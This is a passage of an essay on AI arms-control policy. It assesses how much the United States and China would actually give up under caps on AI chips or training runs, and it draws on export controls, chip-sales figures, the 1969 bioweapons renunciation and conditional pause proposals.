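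In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. These aims are compatible, but pursuing both makes it harder to measure what China concedes. As long as the controls hold China's computing below an agreed cap, China gives up only the option of exceeding the cap later. The cap would begin to limit China once Chinese factories could supply enough good chips or Washington relaxed the controls. A Chinese negotiator who expects either change within two years may reasonably regard the promise as a major concession, while an American who looks at present sales sees no concession at all.

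### The value of what a cap removes

Dasdan's comparison of AI with earlier weapons supports the view that restraint without sacrifice will be rarer in AI. He describes biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and of limited value, and their value was purely military. AI also has economic value, so a state that no longer feared its rivals would still have a reason to develop it.

The wheat rust that the United States stopped replacing in 1969 had cost $800,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $17 billion worth of a single family of chips, the H100 and H200, in the last quarter of 2024. Spending on that scale shows that companies want the chips, so without other evidence, a historian should start by expecting a broad cap on chips to cost more than the 1969 renunciation did.

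This argument applies to AI as a whole, but a treaty would prohibit only part of it. A state would give up nothing for now by banning training runs ten times larger than any company planned, however valuable AI was. It could also accept a strict limit on one dangerous use and lose little commercially. The spending figures are better evidence of what a state would give up under caps low enough to restrict the chips companies are already buying.

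A company or a state also gives up nothing by offering to stop only if others do, until those others accept. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's proposal for a pause in June 2026 depended on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with effective verification.

A government might also limit AI because it fears the technology, even though AI is so valuable. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A government that concluded its own companies could not build their next models safely might stop them without a treaty, and it would then give up very little by signing one.
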